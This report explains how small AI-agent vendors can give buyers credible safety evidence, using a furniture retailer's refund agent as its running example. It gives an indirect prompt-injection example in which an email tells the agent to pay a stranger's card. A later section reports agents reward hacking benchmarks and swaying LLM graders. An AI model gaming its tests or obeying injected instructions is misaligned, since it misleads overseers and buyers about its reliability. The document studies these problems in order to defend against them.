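# What safety evidence small developers of AI agents can credibly give their customers

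## What a buyer who cannot audit an agent needs to know

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, editing records, buying things or running code. Many businesses buy ready-made agents from a vendor, which usually rents the language model from a much larger company, the model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some vendors have fewer than 50 staff, and sometimes fewer than ten. Their customers give the agent access to mailboxes, customer records and payment accounts, but most have neither the staff to test it nor the right to look inside it, so they have to rely on evidence that somebody else produces. Evidence, in the strict sense, is something that would look different if the vendor's claim were false. A line on a website calling an agent safe is only a claim, because the vendor could publish it whether or not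 the agent was safe.

Suppose a vendor with five employees sells an agent to a furniture retailer with 300 staff. The agent reads the retailer's customer-service inbox, looks up each order and issues refunds. The retailer's policy allows refunds of up to $500 within 30 days of delivery and requires a person to handle everything else.

Before switching the agent on, the retailer wants to know whether it follows that policy, and how often it fails over thousands of emails, including angry ones that arrive on day 31. It also wants to know whether outsiders can hijack the agent by hiding instructions in content it reads, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Anyone can write to a customer-service address, and a stranger's email might contain a line telling the agent to send $500 to a new card. How much damage such an email could do depends on what the agent can reach, which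 could range from one inbox and a capped refund tool to the whole mail system and the company's bank account. The vendor's own security matters too, since a thief who steals the retailer's passwords from the vendor doesn't need to trick the agent. Finally, the retailer wants to know who pays if money goes missing.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A vendor can secure its laptops and servers perfectly and still sell an agent that customers can pressure into giving refunds they aren't owed.

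Larger buyers already ask about most of this. In Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 83% named data leakage as a concern about agents, 80% named agents with more access than they need, and 69% said security worries were slowing adoption. SecurityPal's *What Buyers Actually Ask in Security Reviews* (2026) draws on thousands of questionnaires, each with about 100 questions, that buyers sent to software vendors. In 2024 a typical question about AI was whether the customer could opt out of it; by 2025 buyers wanted proof that their data never trained a model. Software Secured, which sells penetration tests (attacks that a company commissions on its own systems to find weak points), lists questions that apply more directly to the refund agent, such as whether a crafted message can abuse the agent's permissions and whether an outside party has tested for this.

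All three companies sell a remedy for the worry they describe, so the percentages warrant some caution. SecurityPal also found that buyers' questions became sharper and more technical, but that buyers did not ask for many new kinds of evidence. They still expect mostly the documents that they expected of ordinary software companies. This finding is more believable because it does not help SecurityPal's sales pitch. These buyers also have people to read the answers, while the furniture retailer may have one IT manager.

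### Why competition does not settle it

Good agents may not win customers from bad ones if buyers cannot tell them apart. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why, using the example of used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. Average quality drops, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. In the paper's worked example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no cars sell.

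In an invented example, a careful vendor's refund agent is worth $20,000 a year to a retailer and costs the vendor $14,000 a year to build, test and run. A careless vendor's agent is worth $6,000, after subtracting the bad refunds, and costs $4,000. If half the vendors are careful and the retailer cannot tell which, it will pay at most the average value, $13,000. The careful vendor would lose at least $1,000 a year on each sale, so it leaves the market. The retailer works out that only careless vendors remain and offers no more than $6,000. The retailer and the careful vendor therefore miss a sale that would have created $6,000 a year of value for them to share.

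Real markets have ways round this. Akerlof lists guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate; and licences and certificates. Guarantees and brand names do little for a company of five people, which can pay out no more than it has in the bank and has no well-known name to lose. A trial period helps with ordinary mistakes, because the retailer can check a few hundred refunds by hand. It helps much less with hijacking, because two weeks without an incident may only mean that no attacker has noticed the agent yet.

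So the careful vendor needs something to show buyers. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when showing something is enough. In its example, workers produce either 1 or 2 units of value, and an employer cannot see which. Reaching a level *y* of schooling costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, perhaps because they find it easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker skips the schooling if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1. A more productive worker gets it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* lies between 1 and 2, and the employer can then infer productivity from schooling. Schooling makes nobody more productive in this example, and it separates the two groups only because it costs the less productive workers more.

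In the refund agent example, suppose the retailer pays $20,000 to a vendor with a badge and $6,000 to one without it. With the badge, the careful vendor makes $6,000 per customer before paying for the badge, so it can afford the badge only if it costs less than $6,000 per customer. The careless vendor makes $2,000 per customer without the badge and $16,000, minus the cost of the badge, with it, so it will go without the badge only if the badge costs it more than $14,000 per customer.

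If the badge costs every vendor $3,000, both vendors buy it and the retailer is back to guessing. If it costs $10,000, only the careless vendor still profits from buying it, so the badge marks out the bad agents. A fixed fee also weighs more heavily on small vendors. An audit that costs $30,000 a year comes to $6,000 per customer for a vendor with five customers, which is the careful vendor's whole margin, but $60 per customer for a vendor with 500. The cost of a signal includes fees, staff time, the engineering a bad product would need before it could pass, and the expected loss from getting caught in a lie. A signal works only if it costs bad vendors so much more than good ones that only the good ones buy it.

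*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how buyers cope with a signal of quality that is only partly reliable. The 330 online participants earned money for correct decisions on loan applications, suspicious hotel reviews and images of skin lesions. In each of 30 rounds, they could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score that was high for every good system but also for one lemon in three, much as a weak product can do well on a favorable test.

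Even this imperfect score helped participants avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons in the pool. The score helped less as the share of lemons rose, and simple arithmetic explains much of that decline. If three systems in ten are lemons, seven good systems and one lemon get high scores, so a high-scoring system is good seven times in eight. If nine in ten are lemons, one good system and three lemons get high scores, so a high-scoring system is good only one time in four. The same high score from a careful vendor is therefore weaker evidence when more of the other vendors are careless.

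Another group had full information, including which systems were lemons, but still delegated only about 58% of their decisions and earned roughly a fifth less than they could have, so good evidence does not guarantee a sale. The experiment tests only the buyers' side of Akerlof's model, since the sellers were simulated and the price was fixed. People earning pennies per answer may also take less care than a firm with its own money at stake.

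### Four questions for any piece of evidence

The retailer cannot look up how difficult or expensive it would have been for a dishonest vendor to get a given badge. It can mostly work this out by asking what exactly the vendor's evidence covers, what faking it would take, whether the retailer can check it itself, and who loses if it is false.

Four kinds of evidence come up often. An auditor's report is an independent examiner's written opinion on whether a company's controls meet stated criteria. The best-known kind in software is the SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's security controls. A certificate is an organization's statement that a product or company met a written standard on a given date. A hardware attestation is a statement of exactly which code ran, signed by a chip platform that isolates a program even from the machine's operator. Insurance is a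 contract under which an insurer takes a fee and promises to pay for specified losses, so it loses money if it misjudges the risk.

Coverage, or scope, means the exact version of the agent that the evidence applies to, including the underlying model, the tools it can use, the data and the period. Even small changes can mean the evidence no longer applies. If the vendor tests its refund agent in March and moves to a cheaper model in June, the March results describe a product that the retailer is not using. Honest evidence also misleads most often because of its scope. An auditor's report on the vendor's office security can be entirely true and have no bearing on whether the agent refunds a wardrobe on day 31.

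Some safety evidence is much harder to fake than others. A developer can type "99% accurate" on a web page in a few seconds. Faking an auditor's report requires forgery or a compliant auditor, and faking a hardware attestation requires a stolen key or a flaw in the chip. But evidence that is hard to fake may not show that the agent behaves well. An attestation that nobody can forge may prove that a certain program ran, and that program may still follow the refund policy badly.

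A buyer can check a safety claim most easily when the evidence is in the buyer's own systems. If a vendor tells a retailer that its agent cannot issue a refund above $500, and the retailer sets that limit in its own payment account, an employee can try a $501 refund and check that it fails. If the vendor provides only a one-page test summary that doesn't list the cases, the employee has no specific case to try.

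The less a retailer can check, the more it matters who loses money if a safety claim is wrong. An insurer that has misjudged the agent pays out of its own funds. A five-person vendor may close instead of paying, and a company too poor to pay what a court could award (a "judgment-proof" company) has little to fear from making a false promise.

### What vendors publish now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public record of what agent developers disclose. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, with 45 fields of information on each as of the end of 2025. The researchers used only public material and corrections from the developers, and ran no tests of their own. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

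Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails (programs that check what an agent reads or does and block some of it), containment, the risks the developer evaluated, internal results, outside testing, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across 30 agents that makes 240 safety fields, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. The developers of 25 agents disclose no internal safety results, and there is no information on third-party testing for 23 agents. Only four agents have a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model it runs on. Business-workflow agents, the group closest to the refund agent, did worst, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

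By contrast, 25 of the 30 agents list a security compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security). The other five have none on record. The first edition of the index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), reported a similar imbalance a year earlier, with ample information on what agents could do and little on safety.

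HubSpot's entry in the Index shows what this means for a buyer. HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships, and its Breeze product lets a business build workflow agents from templates. By default a person must approve an agent's actions, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop one partway. HubSpot lists SOC 2 and compliance with privacy and health-data law, and it uses an open-source guardrail called PurpleLlama. It names the firm that did a penetration test but does not publish the method or results. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether the testers tried to hijack an agent or only probed the website around it, so the first of the four questions, about scope, goes unanswered. HubSpot may well tell paying customers more in private. The Index covers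 public information, so a gap in it does not mean that no testing was done.

The empty fields are also harder to fill from other sources than a buyer might expect. Nearly all of the indexed agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose providers publish long safety reports, and a small vendor can attach one to its sales pitch for free. But no model provider has tested the five-person vendor's refund tool. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers risk false assurance from documents about the model alone, because much of an agent's risky behaviour comes from its tools, memory and planning.

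The Index describes the norm against which buyers measure small vendors, not the small vendors themselves. To qualify, an agent had to be general-purpose. It also needed heavy search traffic, a large following on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI safety commitments. The refund agent would meet neither requirement.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to covering companies of that size. It examines 39 forms that AI vendors filled in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The form has 23 open questions, including how the vendor measures performance and what the current results are. The study also draws on interviews with nine people on the vendors' side, eight of them from organisations with 50 staff or fewer. Most of the products, which included chatbots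 for residents and tools for reviewing building permits, were not agents in the full sense.

Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. No vendor that reported results used a publicly available dataset, so no buyer could repeat the test. The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, where competitors can read them, and vendors also worried about legal exposure. Several treated the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some buyers did not press for results. A finance specialist for a small city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to hear how the product solved the problem.

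Government staff who wanted to judge quality often relied on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates because they had nothing comparable on how the AI behaves. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" on a form but did not describe the test. A retailer given that figure for a refund agent would not be able to tell whether the other 10% were clumsy replies or refunds to the wrong people.

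## Pieces Technologies: a published error rate

The simplest safety evidence a vendor can offer is a number from its own tests. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that used a language model to summarise patients' records for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write false statements that sound true, and a false line in a summary could lead to the wrong treatment. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced a settlement with the company. His office called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals (Texas Attorney General, 2024).

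The product was not an agent, since it only wrote summaries for staff to read. But the vendor of the refund agent might publish a similar number, such as "fewer than 1 in 100,000 refunds break your policy". In both cases the vendor defines a failure, runs the test and counts the failures, and the buyer sees only the result. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to catch, because a refund can go out before anyone looks, whereas a nurse may notice an odd line in a summary before acting on it.

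Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It objected that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). Pieces also said that the industry had no common way to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it had spent several years building its own. Neither the press release nor the rebuttal gives a corrected rate or the number of summaries checked, so an outsider cannot tell who was right.

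The settlement carried no fine. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose how it defines and calculates it. Alternatively, it may hire an independent auditor to substantiate the product's performance, and advertise what the auditor finds. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces must also warn current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses, notify its directors and employees of the order, and submit to monitoring. The order lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one.

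Disclosing a method costs a vendor almost nothing, but it helps only buyers who can judge the method. The furniture retailer, with its one IT manager, would get more from an auditor's finding, but a five-person vendor may not be able to afford an audit.

### How many tests a low rate needs

Pieces had earlier made a much weaker claim. In August 2023 it announced that its tool had written more than a million summaries with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, and said it guaranteed that rate by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The rate it later advertised, 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, is 100 times lower. A reader could easily miss the difference, because the 2023 announcement also gives the rate as "<.001", with no percent sign.

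The lower rate takes far more testing to support. Suppose a product fails each case independently with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

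Claiming an error rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 cases without an error, and claiming one below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000. If a single error occurs, the stricter claim requires about 474,000 cases. A physician who spent a minute on each summary would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to check 300,000.

Pieces at least had enough summaries to check, because at its 2023 pace it wrote 300,000 in about two months. Most small vendors don't have that many outputs to check. If the refund agent has five customers and each receives 10,000 refund requests a year, the vendor would have to check every decision for six years and find no mistakes to support an error rate below 1 in 100,000. A vendor of that size that advertises such a rate almost certainly cannot have measured it.

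Suppose instead that the vendor reports 500 tests with no failures. The upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. The agent may be much better than that, or even perfect, but the tests cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 0.6%. At that rate, a retailer with 10,000 requests a year would see about 60 wrong decisions. If each one cost the full $500 the agent may refund, the retailer would lose about $30,000 a year, more than the $20,000 that even the careful vendor's agent was worth to it.

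### What the formula assumes

The calculation holds only if the test cases resemble the retailer's real requests. A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate for one kind of request. If only ten of the 500 test emails came from customers who wrote just after the 30-day limit, and the agent handled all ten correctly, its failure rate for such customers could still be as high as 26% (from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases). Hijacking is even harder to test for, because an attacker looks for an email that works rather than sending one at random, so tests against deliberate attacks need a different design.

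The cases also have to be independent. A vendor could write 25 emails and have a language model reword each one 20 times to get 500 tests. If the agent treats all the versions of an email alike, the vendor has in effect run only 25 tests, and the upper bound is about 11%.

An error rate also depends on how many of the failures are detected. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picked summaries at random, and that a second AI system compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged ones. This saves physicians a great deal of time, but errors that the second system misses are never counted. If the screening catches a share *s* of the failures, a clean result gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(*n* × *s*). With screening that catches half, Pieces would need 600,000 clean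 summaries instead of 300,000. A vendor can estimate *s* by having a person read a random sample of the unflagged cases, or by planting known errors and counting how many the screening finds. The refund agent's vendor has the same problem if its scoring program checks the amount of each refund but not whose card received it.

The product must also stay the same during the test and afterwards. In the 2023 announcement, the chief executive of Pieces said that the error rate was "improving rapidly". If so, a rate collected over many months averages several versions of the product, but the customer gets only the latest. When the refund vendor switches to a cheaper model, it should restart its count of clean cases from zero.

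Finally, the formula assumes that the vendor reports every test it ran. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.6% has only a 5% chance of passing 500 cases in a row. But if the vendor tries 20 fresh batches of 500, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures. If it publishes only that batch, the buyer learns almost nothing, even though the claim is true.

### What the law adds

Publishing an invented error rate can be illegal. The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the law at issue in the Pieces case, allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar national ban on deceptive business practices, which requires a company to have adequate evidence for a performance claim when it makes the claim. A vendor that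 publishes a guessed error rate therefore breaks this rule even if the guess turns out to be right.

The FTC applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado neither built nor tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on abstracts of research papers, and posted it online with their test results. Workado took the 98.3% from their results on academic text, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On a mix of human and AI-written text that was not academic, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The FTC's press release incorrectly gives the 53% as the "accuracy rate".

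An agent vendor could easily repeat Workado's mistake, which was to rely on a number that someone else had measured honestly but on a different task. A refund vendor does much the same when it quotes its model provider's test scores as evidence about its own agent.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from claiming that its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado must keep the test data, its reasons for choosing that data, a record of how it kept training data out of the test, and the statistical analysis. Keeping the same records would be useful for any vendor that plans to publish an error rate.

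The order lets the FTC demand the records, but customers still see only the number. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and it declined. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the evidence on the company's website, but the final order does not include it.

### Rare and late enforcement

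Penalties for false claims about AI are uncommon and slow. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing from April 2025 to early 2026. Workado made its accuracy claims from November 2022 to June 2024, and the final order came 14 months after they stopped. Neither that order nor the Pieces settlement required any payment.

Later cases involved more money. In March 2026 the FTC settled with Air AI, which sold an AI customer-service app. The FTC had accused it of misleading small businesses about likely earnings, refund guarantees and the performance of its products. The judgment was for $18 million, but AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* reports that the operators had to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total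 to settle charges that they made false claims about an AI marketing service. States have also begun to pursue the largest developers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

Whether this deters a careless vendor depends on how much the vendor gains by lying. In the earlier example, a careless vendor that passed for a careful one gained $14,000 a year per customer, or $70,000 with five customers. If regulators punished one false claim in 100, the penalty would have to exceed $7 million to outweigh a single year's gain. No five-person company could pay that, and the judgment against Air AI was also more than the defendant had in the bank.

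The penalties can go beyond fines. Workado had to email its subscribers that the FTC said it lacked proof for its claims, and the order binds the company for 20 years. The Air AI settlement permanently bans both the company and its operators from selling business opportunities, so the ban would still apply to the operators if they closed the company. These consequences matter most to founders who expect to stay in the business.

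The law also discourages some honest vendors from publishing anything. Some of the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worried about legal exposure. A vendor that publishes a specific rate accepts a risk that its silent competitors avoid, which counts slightly in its favour, but whether it can produce the test records matters much more.

### What a credible number states

The refund vendor could publish something like this:

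> From 2 to 13 March 2026 we tested version 2.3 of the agent, on the model and settings that customers now use. It decided 3,000 refund requests, drawn at random from a year of emails to four furniture retailers. We counted as a failure any refund that the retailer's written policy did not allow, or that went to a card not used for the order. Two employees checked every decision against the order records and found two failures, a failure rate of 0.07%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.21%. The test did not cover deliberate attacks, and we ran no other tests on this version.

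At two minutes per decision, one person could check all 3,000 in 100 hours, or two people could each check all of them in a combined 200 hours, which a company of five can manage. The result looks much less impressive than "below 1 per 100,000", but the retailer can use it. On 10,000 requests a year, the upper bound is about 21 wrong refunds, and the retailer can decide whether that is acceptable.

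Because of the statement, the retailer could also ask for the list of cases, with customers' names removed, and grade a random 100 itself in an afternoon. That would not confirm a rate as low as 0.07%, but it would show whether the vendor and the retailer agree on what counts as a correct refund. The retailer could then run the agent on a few hundred of its own old emails, with the payment tool switched off, and compare the agent's decisions with those its staff made.

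## τ-bench and attack competitions: what a vendor's own tests can show

A new vendor doesn't have a year of customer emails to test its agent on, and it shouldn't let an untested agent pay out real money. It can instead build a test harness, which consists of a set of tasks, a simulated business for the agent to act in, and code that scores the results. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, published a harness called τ-bench in June 2024, and model providers and researchers have used it widely since. Anyone can read its tasks and scoring code, and outsiders who did so found many problems in them.

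The original τ-bench has 50 tasks set at a simulated airline and 115 at a simulated online shop. In each task, a language model plays a customer and follows instructions the agent can't see, such as to exchange an item for another version and pay with a particular card. The agent gets the company's written policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. The customer and agent exchange messages, and when the conversation ends, the scoring code compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's messages include certain facts.

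Because the score depends on the database, an agent cannot pass by writing a convincing message about a refund it never made. The vendor of the refund agent could build a small version of this test with a few hundred invented orders, a model that plays angry customers emailing for refunds on wardrobes delivered 31 days ago, and a check that the agent issued no refunds.

### Passing once and passing every time

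An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because language models generate text partly at random and the simulated customer's messages vary too. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all *k* attempts, averaged over the tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts overall. If every task is equally hard, its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds at a task eight times in a row, is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the other half, its pass^8 is the average of 100% and 0.8⁸ (17%), or 58%. If it always fails at one task in ten and always succeeds at the rest, its pass^8 is 90%.

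To estimate pass^k, the vendor runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The estimate is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With nine successes in ten attempts and *k* = 2, it is 36/45, or 80%.

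Squaring the observed success rate overstates the reliability of inconsistent agents, though it is simpler than using the formula. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%. A vendor that runs the task twice and squares the success rate will get 100% a quarter of the time, 25% half the time and 0% the rest, for an average of 37.5%. The formula gives 100% if both attempts succeed and 0% otherwise, for the correct average of 25%.

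When τ-bench came out, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 (the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts) was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must have been dependable at some tasks and poor at others.

A retailer receives each email only once, so its expected losses depend on the ordinary success rate. An agent that gets 90% right will mishandle about 1,000 of 10,000 requests, whatever its pass^8. But a pass^8 close to the ordinary rate means the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If the agent fails only on requests about orders that arrived in two deliveries, the retailer can send those requests to a person, which wouldn't help if the agent failed on one in ten requests of every kind.

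### Errors in the answer key

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench on an agent that returned nothing. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. Some of the simulated airline customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response to these requests leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes.

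Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for tests of this kind and applied it to ten popular ones. In seven, the scoring could pass failed work or fail good work. In seven, an agent could pass a task without the skill it was supposed to test, or be unable to pass even with that skill. All ten had gaps in how they reported results.

The refund vendor's test would have the first problem if, say, 40 of its 100 emails called for a refusal, because an agent that did nothing would score 40%. The vendor can deal with this by reporting refusals and payouts separately and by publishing the do-nothing score next to the agent's own. Some newer tests avoid the problem by design. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which covers investment-banking work, an agent that does nothing scores zero because it has produced no files. But *Veritas* (2026) found that on some tasks in τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench,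 the scoring code still does not distinguish a correct run from no action.

Other errors made agents look worse than they were. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every τ-bench task by hand at Amazon and found that some answers in the key broke the simulated company's own policy. The answer to one retail task exchanged an item for an identical one, although the policy allows exchanges only for a different version, so an agent that followed the policy failed. They also found 31 of the 50 airline briefs and 53 of the 115 retail briefs too vague. Some told the customer to pay with "the credit card" when the customer had two on file and the scoring code accepted only one.

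They put the highest reachable score at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. The same model, GPT-5, averaged 45.3% over three runs on the original airline tasks and 78.9% on their corrected versions. For the shop, its average rose from 77.1% to 81.4%.

*τ-bench (airline, clean)*, from a Princeton University team that runs agents on public tests, now keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The best of the 13 agents listed scores 83.1%. Twenty-six tasks are very few for a claim about safety. By the 3/*n* rule, even an agent that passed all of them could still have a failure rate as high as about 11%.

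An answer key can also be wrong because the policy behind it can reasonably be read in more than one way. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the airline's policy clause by clause and finds 15 places where a competent employee could justify more than one action. One of them concerns vouchers for delayed flights. Cuadron and colleagues read the policy as offering a voucher only to customers who change or cancel their booking, so they marked τ-bench's answer as an error. Cao considers that answer to follow from one of two defensible readings.

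Cao then looked at how three models handled the airline tasks, with four attempts at each. On the seven tasks that depended on an unclear clause, the models succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 51% on the other tasks, and their results varied more from one attempt to the next. GPT-5 was the best of the three on the other tasks, but its success rate fell the most on these seven, from 64.5% to 32.1%. A buyer who compared the models on overall score would have underestimated GPT-5's lead on the other tasks.

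Sierra repaired many of the tasks in March 2026, and its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits the Amazon audit and contributions from Anthropic, among others. Cao counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven unclear ones, but none to the policy. Two of the repaired tasks depend on the same clause, yet the new key allows a workaround in one but not the other.

The shop's policy had two unclear clauses as well, but neither affected a score, because both concerned what an agent may do to an order it has already changed, and the shop's tools reject any second change. The furniture retailer's refund policy has a similar gap. It allows refunds of up to $500 but does not cover a customer who asks for two $300 refunds on one order. The retailer should settle that before anyone writes an answer key. If its payment tool also tracked the total refunded on each order, it would no longer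 matter how the agent read the rule.

Sierra reports that text agents that reason before replying now score about 85% on the repaired tasks. Some of the rise since 2024 comes from better agents and some from a better answer key, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. These tasks also give the agent the whole policy at the start, whereas Sierra's newer banking tasks make it search 698 documents for the right rule. When Sierra released the banking tasks, the best model succeeded on about 25% of them, or 40% when it was given the relevant documents directly. A retailer whose returns rules are scattered over several manuals should therefore not expect 85%. The announcement gives scores for the model providers' models but not for the agents Sierra sells.

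### Playing to the test

Publication let Amazon and Princeton find these errors, but it also gives every vendor the questions in advance. In December 2025 the Princeton team removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples that came with the agent included tasks from the test. This can easily happen by accident. Even without a leak, a vendor can keep adjusting its agent's instructions until the agent passes the public tasks, and the agent may handle a real customer's email no better than before.

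Agents also cheat on tests without help from their vendors. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the work it should measure. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents had gamed the score in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported similar behaviour in cybersecurity tests (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

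Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a program that searches agent tests for ways to score well without doing the tasks. It found 219 separate flaws, and on nine of the ten popular tests they examined, it achieved near-perfect scores without completing a single task. On four tests with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of tasks that an agent could cheat on from nearly 100% to under 10%.

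These rates do not carry over to a refund agent. Many of the tests involve agents that write code or operate a computer, which may be able to reach the answers or the scoring files. A refund agent with three tools has far fewer ways to interfere with its own score. However, some tests use a second language model to grade the agent's output, and Wang and colleagues list cases in which the agent's text can sway that grader. This flaw could still affect a refund agent, but a vendor avoids it by checking the payment records to grade refunds.

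### Making a vendor's own test believable

*BankerToolBench* includes a set of private tasks to check whether a model does well only on the public ones. A vendor gains little credibility by holding back tasks from itself, but a customer can hold back tasks from the vendor. The retailer could set aside 200 old emails that the vendor never sees. If the agent gets 98% right on the vendor's 200 emails and 88% on the retailer's, the gap is too large to be explained by chance, and the retailer should rely on the second figure.

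The vendor can also send the retailer a dated test plan before the run, stating the agent's version, the number of cases, the number of attempts at each and what counts as a failure. The retailer then supplies or picks the cases. With fresh cases and a fixed plan, the vendor cannot run 20 batches and publish the best one, or decide after seeing the results that a refund to the wrong card was a minor error.

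Full logs, which include every message and tool call, show readers how the agent passed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search the logs of its own past tests for cheating. It warns that spot checks may miss behaviour as infrequent as cheating, and encourages testers to describe how they reviewed their logs. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, has an unusually thorough review, in which language models read every run and people checked each suspected case of cheating by hand. The published list includes attempts to cheat that the test blocked, and the researchers released 11 borderline cases separately. A small vendor could review a few hundred refund conversations this way in a day or two. Publishing logs doesn't stop a dishonest vendor from inventing them, which hardware-signed proof of a test run is meant to prevent.

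A rerun by an outsider is harder to fake than any of these, and the model fees can be low. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a run of all 50 tasks cost between $0.31 and $180.49. One of the two agents that shared the top score of 56% cost $11.36, or about 23 cents a task. At that price, running 3,000 refund cases would cost about $680, much less than the staff time to prepare them.

The outsider has to run the vendor's actual product, not just the model inside it. The Princeton leaderboard lists each entry by its model and its scaffold, the software around the model. Two entries that use OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting, but with different scaffolds, scored 56% and 18%.

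### Why the builder's own tests miss things

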